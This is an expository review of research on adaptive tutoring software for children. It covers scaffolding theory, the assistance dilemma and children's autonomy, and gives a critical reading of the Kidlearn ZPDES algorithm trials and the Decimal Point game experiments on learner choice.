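# Adaptive AI support in children's learning: engagement, help and the child's own choices

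## What adaptive scaffolding is, and three meanings of a child's autonomy

Adaptive learning systems are teaching programs that change tasks, hints and pace according to what a pupil has done so far. The simpler ones pick the next exercise from a stock. Some newer ones are chatbots that talk a pupil through a problem in ordinary language. A teacher, a parent or the child could make the same adjustments instead. Researchers have asked since the 1970s how much of this adjusting a helper should do, at first about mothers and human tutors and later about software.

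In *The Why?* (2021), the text of a 2002 lecture, the psychologist David Wood described two six-year-olds playing shop. Lee has to work out whether the coins on the table will buy an eraser that costs 18 pence. He counts the ten-pence piece as one, gets to 14 and says there isn't enough. The girl next to him picks up the coin, tells him it is ten, and counts on from it slowly, penny by penny, to 18. Lee then tries again and gets it right. The next day he manages a variety of counting-on tasks alone.

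If a program takes the girl's place, it can make all five of the decisions involved in helping Lee or leave some of them to him. The first two are which task he does, such as counting coins, and how hard it is, such as whether the eraser costs 18 pence or an easier 12. The third is when he gets help. Help that arrives only when the learner asks for it is *on-demand help*, while help timed by the program's own rules, such as at once or after a second wrong answer, is *system-timed help*. The fourth is how much help he gets, from a nudge towards the coin to the whole count done for him. The fifth is when the exercise ends, which could be when Lee has had enough or when he has met a *mastery rule*, a requirement to show success, such as three correct answers in a row, before moving on.

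### Scaffolding and its rule

Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross gave *scaffolding* its usual meaning in 1976, in a paper about a tutor who taught children of three, four and five to build a wooden pyramid. They meant help that lets a child finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts". A later review, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), identified three characteristics. *Contingency* means giving more support after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. *Fading* means withdrawing support as the learner becomes able to do without it. The aim is *transfer of responsibility*, in which the learner takes charge of the task. Lee's helper did all three when she stepped in after his mistake, stepped back after one demonstration, and left the last count to him.

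*Adaptive scaffolding* is temporary support that a system adjusts to what the learner has shown, so that the learner can do what they cannot yet do alone. A hint button that always gives everyone the same hint may be useful, but it is not adaptive scaffolding.

Textbooks usually explain scaffolding together with the *zone of proximal development*, an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Lee's zone included counting on from ten but presumably not long division. The education writer Carl Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that Wood and his co-authors did not originally cite Vygotsky and that later researchers connected the two ideas. A tutor can use the zone to decide roughly what to teach, but not what to do next. The contingency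 rule is an attempt to fill that gap.

Wood sorted a tutor's moves into five levels by how much control they take from the child. The lowest level is general encouragement ("You have a go"), followed by a specific verbal hint, a hint with pointing, a choice between two options, and a demonstration of the step itself. The tutor should help as soon as the child is in trouble, help more if that fails, and help less after the child succeeds. Wood thought of each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs. He also admitted that tutors rarely work this way. They tend to repeat what they have already said, in more detail, until the message is lost.

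The rule is well known but less well tested. VanLehn (2007) cites a 1975 study by Wood and David Middleton in which young children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors in that study only showed the whole assembly and asked the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". In 1978 Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton tested four ways of teaching on 32 children, eight for each, and the contingent group did far better than the others.

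Nobody repeated that experiment directly for more than four decades. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 285 three-year-olds, whose tutors taught by demonstration, by words alone, by alternating between the two, or contingently. The tutors were about as accurate as those of 1978 (68.9% against 70%), but the children taught contingently did no better on their own afterwards than the others. According to Hendrick, who interviewed Nienke Smit, the other three groups closely matched their 1978 counterparts. Only the eight children taught contingently in 1978 stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than the contingent group in the new study. With so few children, their better results could easily be due to chance.

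In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit thinks scaffolding can work, but less well than people believed, and that its effect depends on timing and dosage. She also suspects that many three-year-olds cannot hold joint attention with a tutor for long enough. The replication therefore leaves open how contingent help affects a nine-year-old learning fractions, but designers who build the 1978 rule into software can no longer cite the 1978 result as proof.

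Wood separated the choice of what to work on next from the support given on the current task. Adaptation *between* tasks means choosing the next exercise, its topic and its difficulty. Help *within* a task means hints, prompts and worked steps on the current exercise. A program can do either without the other. One program may pick every exercise and offer no hints, while a chatbot may give many hints on whatever homework the child brings. These two programs leave the child quite different decisions to make.

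Wood found timing the hardest problem. The commercial tutoring systems he looked at stepped in after a fixed interval or a fixed number of attempts, and he found no general rule for how long a particular learner should struggle. So he and Heather Wood let the child decide when to ask for help, and programmed the computer to adjust only how much it gave. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that step in without being asked, and warn that because generative AI adjusts constantly, it is hard to judge when and how to withdraw support.

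### Engagement, and three things people call autonomy

People often praise adaptive programs for keeping children engaged. *Engagement* can mean how much a child does (behavioural), how much the child thinks (cognitive), or how much the child enjoys or cares about the task (emotional). These can vary independently. A girl who cheerfully guesses her way through forty exercises shows high behavioural and emotional engagement but little cognitive engagement. *Exploration* means trying varied activities or actions without instructions about which to try. A child who is absorbed in one activity for an hour may be engaged without exploring.

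"Autonomy" needs even more careful definition. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop in Germany, defines the related idea of human agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events. This is a reasonable ideal, but a classroom measure of it would combine several things that don't always occur together.

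*Learner control* means the decisions the system leaves to the child about task, difficulty, help or stopping. An observer can determine it from the system's design without asking the child.

*Perceived autonomy* is a child's feeling of acting by their own will, however many options they have. The idea comes from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. They hold that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others), and that motivation suffers when their surroundings frustrate those needs. Autonomy in this theory does not mean independence. A boy who follows his teacher's suggestion because he sees the point of it is acting autonomously, but he may not be if he picks one of six worksheets and resents them all.

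*Self-regulation* is the skill of planning, monitoring and judging one's own learning. It is the child's skill, not a feature of the program, and it develops slowly.

Suppose Lee gets an app with a menu of every counting game. He has learner control because he chooses freely, and perceived autonomy because he feels that the choice is his. But he has little self-regulation. Every day he picks the game with prices under ten pence because he always wins it, and he never notices that he cannot start from a ten-pence piece and count on. An older girl may have self-regulation but lack learner control. She knows that she guessed her way through three fraction questions and wants to go back, but the program has registered mastery and moves her on.

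People can also feel autonomous without having any real control. Vishnu Murty, Sarah DuBrow and Lila Davachi found in 2015 that adults remembered material better after making a choice that had no real influence on what they saw. So an experiment may raise perceived autonomy without giving anyone a decision to make. Even when it does let people decide, it may not teach them to decide well.

### The assistance dilemma

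Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the central design problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. McLaren, in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, quotes their question of how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding assistance so that students learn best. Help gets a stuck child moving again, but it can also replace the work the child would have learned from, such as recalling a fact, trying a step or noticing that the step was wrong. Withholding help preserves that work but leaves some children stuck and learning nothing.

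Advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery have argued for decades over how much help to give learners. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement of the problem from a research centre for the science of learning, proposes identifying the dimensions along which help varies and then finding the best level for a given goal and state of knowledge. It rejects the idea that one camp will turn out to be right. On this view, the right amount of help for a child can change from one day to the next.

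Help may also vary along more than one dimension. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou et al., 2026) separates how much work a system does from what the learner must decide before help arrives. A tutor could do all of Lee's counting for him and still require him to say first what the silver coin is worth. The distinction applies to a six-year-old as well as to an adult, but the paper's experiment used adults learning to program, so whether children benefit from the separation is an open question.

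The dilemma is harder to resolve with children because letting them decide when to ask for help is less reliable. McLaren points out that using help well takes metacognitive skill, because learners have to judge their own understanding. Wood, summarising research on children's help seeking, reported that those who know less and struggle more are on average less likely to ask for help when they are in trouble, and less able to use the help they get. Many learners also pick tasks that are too easy when left to choose their own.

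In a 2019 study of memory in kindergarten and primary-school children, Azzurra Ruggeri, Douglas Markant and colleagues reported that children began to benefit from controlling their own studying at around age six, and that the benefit grew through the primary years. The task was far simpler than a mathematics course, but the result suggests that a choice that helps a ten-year-old may do little for a five-year-old.

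Children presumably learn to judge their own learning partly by doing it, so they lose practice when a program makes the decisions for them. For example, a program that always points out errors first gives a child few chances to find them. A child's poor choices may therefore be as much a reason to offer small choices with some guidance as to remove choice.

### Showing one thing and hiding the rest

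Help can also affect what a child tries outside the lesson. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave preschoolers in a science museum an unfamiliar toy made of coloured plastic pipes. It did four things. Pulling one tube out of another made a squeak, a hidden button lit up the end of a tube, a small pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face in reverse.

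The first experiment had 85 children aged 48 to 72 months (mean 58). The experimenter told 25 of them that she would show how her toy worked, made it squeak twice, and said that this was how it worked. She gave 20 others the same lesson but broke off immediately afterwards because she had forgotten to write something down. Another 20 saw her make the toy squeak as if by accident, and the remaining 20 saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked, and left them to play.

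In the second experiment, with 64 other children in the same age range (mean 61 months), some children only overheard the lesson. The experimenter taught either the child, another child two metres away, or the child's own parent how to make the toy squeak. In a fourth condition, she made the toy squeak for her own amusement while the child watched.

| What the child saw | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
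|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| Full lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Direct lesson | 70 s | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 105 s | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to a parent | 84 s | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
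| Adult amusing herself | 125 s | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who got the full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first 60 seconds, so shorter play does not explain the difference. In the second experiment, overhearing a lesson given to another child had much the same effect as a direct lesson, but overhearing one given to a parent did not. Play time did not differ reliably in that experiment. The main tests compared sets of groups, such as the full lesson against the other three conditions together, so they do not establish every pairwise difference in the table.

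Bonawitz and colleagues see the narrowing as a sensible inference and not as obedience or boredom. They model it with Bayes' rule, which describes how a learner should revise beliefs in the light of evidence:

$$P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P_L(h), \qquad P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis about what the toy does and *d* is the demonstration. The left-hand formula gives the learner's belief after the demonstration, which is the prior belief weighted by how likely a teacher would be to show *d* if *h* were true. The right-hand formula describes a helpful teacher, who favours demonstrations that lead the learner to the truth.

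As an invented example, suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and lights up. A helpful teacher whose toy does both would nearly always show both functions, so suppose she shows the squeak alone one time in ten. A child who sees her show only the squeak should then go from 50% to about 91% confidence that there is no light (1 divided by 1.1). If an adult sets off the squeak by accident, the child should stay at 50%, because the accident is equally likely with either toy. An interruption also weakens the inference, since the teacher might have been about to show more. Children who overhear a lesson for another child, who presumably knows as little as they do, draw the inference in a way that they do not from a lesson for a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that children may have been less attentive to the lesson for their parent, although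 they learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

In these experiments, an adult rather than software taught one fact about one toy, and the children played for a few minutes. The experiments measured exploration, not perceived autonomy or self-regulation, and included no later test of learning. The lesson also came before the children had touched the toy, whereas a hint in a tutoring program often follows an attempt. If the model is right, whether a hint on a screen narrows exploration should depend on whether the child takes the program for a knowledgeable helper who has chosen what to show, but the experiments did not test this. Bonawitz and colleagues did not conclude that adults should stop teaching, since a teacher with enough time could have shown all four functions. They suggested that merely delaying instruction until the child has had a chance to explore might preserve some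 discovery.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested something similar with 148 Hungarian preschoolers, again aged 48 to 72 months, and a new toy with four functions. In one condition, the adult demonstrated a function and told the child that this was how the toy could be played with. In another, the child found a function alone, and the adult made the same remark afterwards. Both groups later spent just over half of their playtime on the highlighted function. But the children who had watched a demonstration tried 4.44 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.75 for those who had found the function themselves and about 6.1 in the two matching conditions without the remark.

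The difference in the number of other functions found was in the same direction but was not significant after correction. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the conditions, the remark was associated with somewhat less varied play, so it may do slight harm even when it follows a child's own discovery. Starting with discovery did not work for ten further children in the two discovery conditions, who were unwilling or unable to find even one function by themselves. The experimenters replaced them with children who could.

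## Kidlearn: the algorithm picks the exercise, the child picks the pictures

Lee's shop game also exists as software. In Kidlearn, a tablet program for children aged seven and eight, the child sees an object with a price tag and drags notes and coins out of a wallet to pay for it. In other exercises, the child is the shopkeeper and gives change. Both roles can involve one object or two, which makes four types of exercise, each with several levels. A price of 8 euros is harder than a price of 5 because the child has to split it up instead of paying with a single note.

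Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, built Kidlearn with a specialist in maths teaching and a group of primary-school teachers, mainly to test an algorithm that picks the exercises. The child can't choose the task, its difficulty or when the session ends, but can get an extra clue by tapping a smiling face in a hat. The program also adds clues by itself as the child makes attempts, and after three wrong answers it shows the solution and moves on. In some versions, the child also chooses what to shop for.

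### How the algorithm picks an exercise

The algorithm is ZPDES (Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success). It rests on the *learning progress hypothesis*, which holds that people find it rewarding to get better at something. Curiosity should therefore draw a child towards activities where she is improving, and away from those she has mastered or cannot do at all. Her progress makes her want to continue, which leads to more progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, one of Kidlearn's designers, had earlier used the idea with Frédéric Kaplan to model curiosity in machines.

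Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013) turned the hypothesis into a procedure in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. A "multi-armed bandit" is the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to spend money trying them all before favouring the best one. In Kidlearn, giving the child an exercise is like pulling a lever, and the child's progress is the payout. Unlike an ordinary slot machine's payout, this progress stops once the child has mastered the exercise, so the program has to keep updating its estimates.

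After each answer, ZPDES compares the child's latest answers on that kind of exercise with the ones just before. For an even number *d* of recent answers, the progress *r* at time *t* is

$$r = \frac{1}{d/2}\sum_{k=t-d/2+1}^{t} C_k \;-\; \frac{1}{d/2}\sum_{k=t-d+1}^{t-d/2} C_k$$

where $C_k$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a girl has done eight exercises in which she buys two objects. She got one of the first four right and three of the last four, so *r* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If she had got all eight right, or all eight wrong, *r* would be zero.

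The program then updates its running estimate *w* for that kind of exercise, and uses the estimates of all *n* open kinds to set the odds for the next draw:

$$w \leftarrow \beta w + \eta r, \qquad p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{n}$$

The numbers β and η set how much the old estimate and the new result count, and γ is the share of the draw that ignores the estimates and treats all open exercises alike. Take invented settings of 0.5 for β and η and 0.3 for γ. If the girl's estimate for buying two objects was 0.20, it rises to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. With two other types open, the odds come out like this:

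| Exercise type | Progress estimate | Share of all estimates | Chance in the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one object | 0.05 | 10% | 17% |
| Giving change for one object | 0.10 | 20% | 24% |
| Buying two objects | 0.35 | 70% | 59% |

She will probably get another exercise with two objects. Without the random share, an exercise with an estimate of zero would never come up again, even if she had since become ready for it. After drawing a type, the program draws a level within that type in the same way, and then details such as whether the sum involves carrying.

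The algorithm draws only from the activities open to the child at that moment. A teaching expert has to map the activities and specify which ones lead to which. Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe the rules in the current version. When the child's recent success rate across the open levels reaches a threshold, the next level opens, and its starting estimate is set to the lowest among the levels already open. When success on one level passes another threshold, that level can close. Some types of exercise also open only after the child has made enough progress on others. Buying two objects and giving change for one both open when the child has half mastered the third level of buying one object. Giving change for two objects opens when she has half mastered the second level of both buying two objects and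 giving change for one.

These rules can leave a child stuck. If she always gets the exercise on buying one object right, her progress there is zero, so the program rarely offers it. But she may need to reach a higher level of that exercise to unlock anything else. ZPDES deals with this by raising the estimate for whichever exercise is blocking the way. A variant in *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) uses a map of skills instead of exercises, and also retires an exercise once the child succeeds at it too often.

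The estimate is crude, because with eight answers in the window, a single lucky guess moves *r* by a quarter of a point. But the program needs no detailed model of how children learn arithmetic. Clement and colleagues (2013) simulated groups of 1,000 pupils, with each pupil doing 100 exercises. When every pupil could learn from every kind of exercise, ZPDES did about as well as an expert's fixed sequence. It did better than that sequence when some pupils couldn't understand certain exercises, as a child who can't yet read wouldn't understand written prices. If the simulations are a guide, the algorithm should help most in classes where the children differ a lot.

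### A first test in classrooms

The same paper covers a study of 400 children aged seven and eight in 11 schools around Bordeaux. Within each class, one group did not use the software. The other groups played for 40 minutes with exercises chosen by ZPDES, chosen by a second algorithm that estimated each child's skills, or taken from the expert's sequence.

About 95% of the ZPDES group succeeded at one or more exercises in giving change, compared with 75% of the fixed-sequence group. On the hardest kind, giving change for two objects, the ZPDES group reached an average level of 1.05, compared with 0.14 for the other group. But the fixed-sequence group did better at buying one object. Three quarters of them succeeded at the top level of that exercise, while nobody in the ZPDES group did, because the algorithm had moved them on to other exercises.

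Those levels depended partly on which exercises the program offered, not only on what the children could do. The fixed sequence put giving change for two objects at the very end, so few children could have got there in 40 minutes, whatever their ability. The study included tests before and after, but Clement and colleagues used them to compare children who had played with children who had not. The players improved more, which supports practising with the game but doesn't show which way of choosing exercises taught more.

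### The trial with a choice of pictures

The 2024 trial compared the ZPDES algorithm with a fixed sequence of exercises, each with and without a choice of pictures. It covered 265 children aged seven and eight, from 24 classes in 11 primary schools in the Bordeaux district. ZPDES chose the exercises for 144 children, 68 of whom could also choose the pictured objects. The other 121 followed the fixed sequence, and 59 of them could choose the objects.

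The fixed sequence was a credible comparison. A specialist in teaching maths had designed its 27 steps, which covered whole-number prices before prices in cents. A child needed three right answers out of four to move on, so quick children progressed faster than slow ones, but they all followed the same steps in the same order.

Children with a choice saw two objects, or two sets of objects, before each exercise and tapped the one they wanted. Their choice did not affect the difficulty or what came next.

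The trial took four sessions over two weeks, with at least a day between sessions. Children played for 30 minutes in each of the first three, or about an hour and a half in all. The maths test had 20 questions, mostly about money, addition and subtraction. Children took it on the tablet at the start of the first session and again, with new numbers, at the end of the last. The test was separate from the game and didn't include its clues. Several times a session, children showed how they felt by moving a slider between "the worst time of my life" and "the best time of my life". In the last session, they answered yes or no to 21 possible reasons for playing.

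| Measure | Comparison | Averages | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test, out of 20 | Algorithm against fixed sequence | 6.74 → 9.38 against 6.83 → 8.36 | 0.003 |
| Maths test | Whether the effect of choice differs between algorithm and fixed sequence | Not printed for the four groups | 0.049 |
| Maths post-test | Algorithm with choice against fixed sequence with choice | Not printed | 0.014; corrected 0.08 |
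| Summed feelings, up to 600 | Choice against no choice | 426 against 339 | 0.001 |
| Motivation, out of 21 | Choice against no choice | Not printed | 0.064 |
| Motivation | Algorithm with choice against fixed sequence without | 15.35 against 13.73 | 0.034; corrected 0.205 |

Children whose exercises the algorithm chose gained an average of 2.64 points on a 20-point test, and those on the fixed sequence gained 1.53. The spreads that Clément and colleagues report beside these averages are almost certainly standard errors, because they are too small to be standard deviations of individual scores. If so, the extra gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but respectable for 90 minutes of play.

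Learning gains were largest for children who had the algorithm and could choose the pictures, followed by those who had the algorithm without choice, the fixed sequence without choice, and last the fixed sequence with choice. Choosing the pictures therefore seemed to help children when the algorithm picked the exercises and hurt them when the sequence was fixed. Clément and colleagues concluded that this kind of choice is beneficial only when an adaptive system sets the exercises.

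### How firm the result about choice is

The evidence that choice changed children's gains differently under the two programs is not very firm. The test of this, the three-way interaction, has a p value of 0.049, so if choice worked the same way in both programs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The effect is also small (η² = 0.015, or about 1.5% of the variation), compared with 0.034 for the algorithm's advantage. The F statistics printed next to these figures don't match them, although the p values and effect sizes agree with each other.

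An interaction also doesn't show which groups differ. The only pairwise comparison of test scores in the text is between the two groups that had a choice, and the difference is marginal after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). Even a clear difference would show only that the algorithm beat the fixed sequence among children who had a choice. Showing that choice itself helped children on the algorithm, or hurt those on the fixed sequence, would require comparing children with and without a choice within each condition. The text reports neither comparison.

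It is also unclear how children were assigned to groups. Clément and colleagues write that they randomised whole classes, so that neighbours would not see each other's versions, but also that a computer assigned individual children within bands of the same sex, age and pre-test score. If whole classes shared a version, each version had only about six classes, and one excellent teacher or one noisy room could shift a group's average. The analysis treats the 265 children as independent, so its p values would then be too small, and even a slight correction would raise a result at 0.049 above the 0.05 threshold.

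They also excluded 147 of the 414 children who took the pre-test, because those children had missed a session or the final test. (That should leave 267 children, not 265, but the difference hardly matters.) Losing more than a third of the children could skew the results if, for example, bored children were more likely to drop out of one version than another. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves. In the first version of the paper, Clément and colleagues listed the lead author's affiliations as Inria and EvidenceB, a company that sells learning platforms running on ZPDES, and noted that he did the work while at Inria.

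Clément and colleagues suggest an explanation for the reversal, if it is real. Picking an object is rewarding immediately, while the reward of learning comes later. When the program suits the child, learning is rewarding enough to compete, but otherwise the child attends to the pictures and neglects the sums. This is plausible, but their own records of play don't obviously support it. Children on the fixed sequence reached and completed much the same exercises with or without pictures to choose. If the pictures had distracted them, they would probably have fallen behind in the game too, not just on the test.

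### Happier, but more motivated?

The effect of choice on feelings is much clearer than its effect on learning. Over twelve ratings on a scale from −50 to 50, children who could choose averaged about 36 and the others about 28. But two of those ratings came before the children had played, and Clément and colleagues do not report whether the groups already differed then.

The evidence on motivation is weaker. There were no significant main effects or interactions on the questionnaire, and the difference between the highest and lowest groups was no longer significant after correction. The questionnaire comes from self-determination theory, but its single total combines reasons that are separate in the theory. The items include "I like learning new things", "I did what I was told to do" and the fear of feeling ashamed for not trying. Clément and colleagues don't describe reverse-scoring the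 last two, so a high total may reflect many reasons for playing, good and bad. It is also uncertain how well any questionnaire captures a young child's motivation. The trial did not measure self-regulation, and it did not measure perceived autonomy directly, because no item asked whether the children felt that their choices were their own.

The learning progress hypothesis predicts that exercises with high learning progress feel more rewarding. The trial is fairly good evidence that such exercises teach more than a fixed sequence does, but it supports the hypothesis less than the learning results alone might suggest. Choice had the only significant effect reported on feelings, and the trial reported no significant effect on motivation. Ninety minutes may have been too short to detect an effect of the algorithm.

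Clément and colleagues also argue that progress and intrinsic motivation go together only when the learner can choose. They cite a correlation of 0.27 between motivation and learning gains among children who had both the algorithm and a choice. But the correlation was 0.29 among children who had the fixed sequence and no choice, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups' correlations.

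### Varied exercises without exploration

After about 15 exercises, the children whose exercises were chosen by the algorithm began to meet and solve a wider range of exercises, and harder ones, than the other children. The researchers describe them as able to explore a larger set of activities. This fits the usual vocabulary of bandit algorithms, in which "exploration" means that the program tries out different options. But the children had no say in which exercise to try and did the one that appeared on the screen. Unlike Bonawitz's preschoolers, who explored a toy made of pipes when left alone with it, a Kidlearn player explores mainly within an exercise, for instance by finding out whether four two-euro coins make 8 euros as well as a five, a two and a one do.

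Variety may still be good for children, whoever chooses it, and may even account for the algorithm's advantage. Unlike the fixed sequence, the algorithm followed each child's progress, and it also mixed different types of exercise much earlier. A group that received random exercises would have helped to separate these two effects. Clement and colleagues (2013) had ruled that out for their earlier study because random exercises led to too many errors and the constant switching disturbed many pupils, which teachers would not accept. A gentler alternative would be to give each child the sequence that ZPDES had produced for another child, which would keep the variety but remove the personal fit.

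It is also unknown whether seven-year-olds would choose exercises by their own progress if they could. The hypothesis began as an account of what curious learners choose to do, but ZPDES makes that choice for them, so the trial can test progress only as a guide for a program.

### Are pictures a choice about learning?

Children in the choice groups chose which of two objects to buy, but they could not choose the task, its difficulty, when to get help or when to stop, so they had no more learner control than the others. They may have felt more autonomous, and the slider ratings are consistent with that. The choice gave them no practice in self-regulation, because they had nothing to plan and could not make a bad choice.

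In 1996 Diana Cordova and Mark Lepper gave American fourth and fifth graders, aged roughly 9 to 11, computer activities about the order of operations in arithmetic. Some children could choose details that had no bearing on the maths, such as the names and icons in the game. These children enjoyed the activities more and learned more in the same time. Clément and colleagues cite the experiment as support for offering choice, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because choice helped even though all the children got the same arithmetic, with no algorithm fitting it to each one. The games may have differed in how well they held a child's attention, or the harm that choice seemed to do on Kidlearn's fixed sequence may have been due to chance.

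Clément and colleagues deliberately left difficulty and variety to the algorithm and gave the child a choice that could do no damage. They draw on research about decision making, which finds that children's choices are especially prone to error. A child may not know enough to judge which exercise would help, or may misjudge how much progress she is making. Leaving difficulty to the algorithm is a sensible precaution with seven-year-olds, given how often learners pick tasks that are too easy. But no group in the trial chose its own difficulty, as children in some other experiments have, so we can't tell what benefits or drawbacks the precaution had.

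### From the experiment to French schools

ZPDES has since spread well beyond Bordeaux. *Hybridizing adaptive intelligent tutoring systems with generative AI* (Kobylyanskaya, Clerc and colleagues) reports that EvidenceB's platforms run in more than 5,000 schools in France and abroad, with over 40,000 exercises written by experts. One of these platforms, Adaptiv'Math, serves the first years of primary school. Pupils take a diagnostic test of about 15 questions, and the program sorts them into groups with a common starting point. ZPDES then chooses their exercises from the first one onward.

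Another platform, MIA Seconde, covers maths and French for pupils of about 15 in their first year of upper secondary school. In *MIA Seconde*, an article for *Le Monde*, Six (2024) identified ZPDES as the platform's central algorithm. Eight school districts piloted the platform between February and June 2024. The government had planned to extend it nationally that autumn but postponed the extension, according to lea.fr's *MIA Seconde veut renforcer l'apprentissage des maths et du français*.

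Kobylyanskaya and colleagues also describe a larger trial, with 500 fourth graders (about nine years old) across 12 French school districts. One group had exercises chosen by the algorithm, another had the same expert-written material without adaptation, and a third had their usual lessons. The first group did significantly better than both of the others, and the gaps between stronger and weaker pupils and between boys and girls narrowed more. Because the first two groups used the same material, better exercises cannot explain the difference between them. But Kobylyanskaya and colleagues give no effect sizes and cite only two conference talks from June 2025, and several of them work for the company. The trial apparently did not test choice. They also do not mention a choice of pictures in the platforms that schools now use, so the feature behind the 2024 trial's most striking claim may exist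 only in the laboratory's version.

Six asked whether ChatGPT had already made this kind of tutor obsolete. EvidenceB and Inria are now trying to combine the two kinds of system. *GAIMHE*, a paper in French by Kobylyanskaya, Clerc and colleagues, describes the project. ZPDES still chooses the exercises, while language models write new exercises and hints in advance for people to check. The designers also envisage some hints written on the spot, which a pupil could request or the program could offer after several wrong answers or when an exercise takes too long. They plan to compare learning, persistence and motivation in classes using the present system and classes using the new one, but have no classroom results yet.

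## Decimal Point: recommending what a child needs or what a child enjoys

Children in the Kidlearn trial never chose their own exercises. In Decimal Point, a web game about decimals for American fifth and sixth graders, researchers let some pupils choose and compared them with pupils who couldn't. They later tried a compromise, in which the program suggested a game and the pupil decided whether to play it.

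Bruce McLaren and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Decimal Point as a map of an amusement park with 24 mini-games. In one of them, Space Raider, the child shoots spaceships labelled 0.3234, 0.5, 0.82 and 0.634 in order from smallest to largest. A child who thinks that longer decimals are larger will shoot 0.5 first and 0.3234 last. She then has to drag the numbers into the right order and pick the correct explanation from a list. Other mini-games involve adding decimals, continuing a sequence, placing a number on a line, or sorting numbers into "less than" and "greater than" buckets. Wrong answers carry no penalty, but a child has to solve every problem in a mini-game to finish it.

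In the original version, pupils followed a dotted line on the map through the mini-games in a fixed order, playing each one twice, with new numbers the second time. *Student Agency and Game-Based Learning* (Nguyen, Harpstead and colleagues, 2018) reports that 75 pupils who played this version learned more and had more fun than 83 who solved the same problems in a plain computer tutor. The researchers then asked whether giving pupils control over the game would make a difference.

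### Freedom that few pupils used

Their experiment included 158 pupils with a mean age of 11. Half followed the fixed order through all 48 rounds. The other half could play the mini-games in any order, stop once they had finished 12 of them, or play extra rounds after finishing all 24. The researchers call this freedom "agency". It gave pupils control over the task and over stopping, but not over help.

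Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in learning or enjoyment between pupils on the fixed order and pupils with a choice, although they had expected the first group to learn more and the second to enjoy the game more. Both groups started with an average of 35.9 points out of 61. Straight after the game, the fixed-order group scored 42.0 and the free-choice group 40.8. A week later, the free-choice group was ahead, with 43.1 against 41.7. Both groups rated their enjoyment at 4.0 out of 5. Among the 122 sixth graders, the fixed order did produce a small, significant advantage on the test straight after the game, but it had gone a week later. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect in either direction.

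The groups may have been so alike because pupils who could choose their path mostly followed the same one as pupils who had no choice. In the play records, 54 of the 79 pupils with a choice played the standard number of rounds, 15 played fewer and 10 played more. More than a fifth followed the dotted line from beginning to end, although nobody had told them to. On average, about half of a pupil's choices matched the default order. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if children really used their freedom.

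Nguyen and colleagues suggest several reasons. The dotted line may have looked like an instruction. The choices may also have seemed pointless, since playing Space Raider before or after another game filled in the same two icons on the map. The tests counted towards class grades, which may have made pupils reluctant to stop early. And children of this age may lack the self-regulation skills to notice when they have practised enough. The questionnaire measured enjoyment but not perceived autonomy, so we don't know whether the pupils who followed the line felt free.

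### Removing the dotted line

The next experiment, reported in *Exploring the Subtleties of Agency and Indirect Control in Digital Learning Games* (Harpstead, Richey and colleagues, 2019), tested the first of these explanations by comparing maps with and without the line. Game designers use "indirect control" to mean steering players by how a game looks, without giving them orders. Nguyen, Hou and colleagues, in *The Impact of Gender in Learning with Games*, describe the three versions: a fixed order, free choice with the line, and free choice without it. The analysis covered 237 of the 287 pupils who enrolled, with a mean age of nearly 12.

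Pupils without the line strayed significantly further from the default order. They also learned more efficiently, making similar gains from fewer mini-games. The two free-choice versions differed only in the line, so the line probably steered pupils towards the default order in the earlier experiment.

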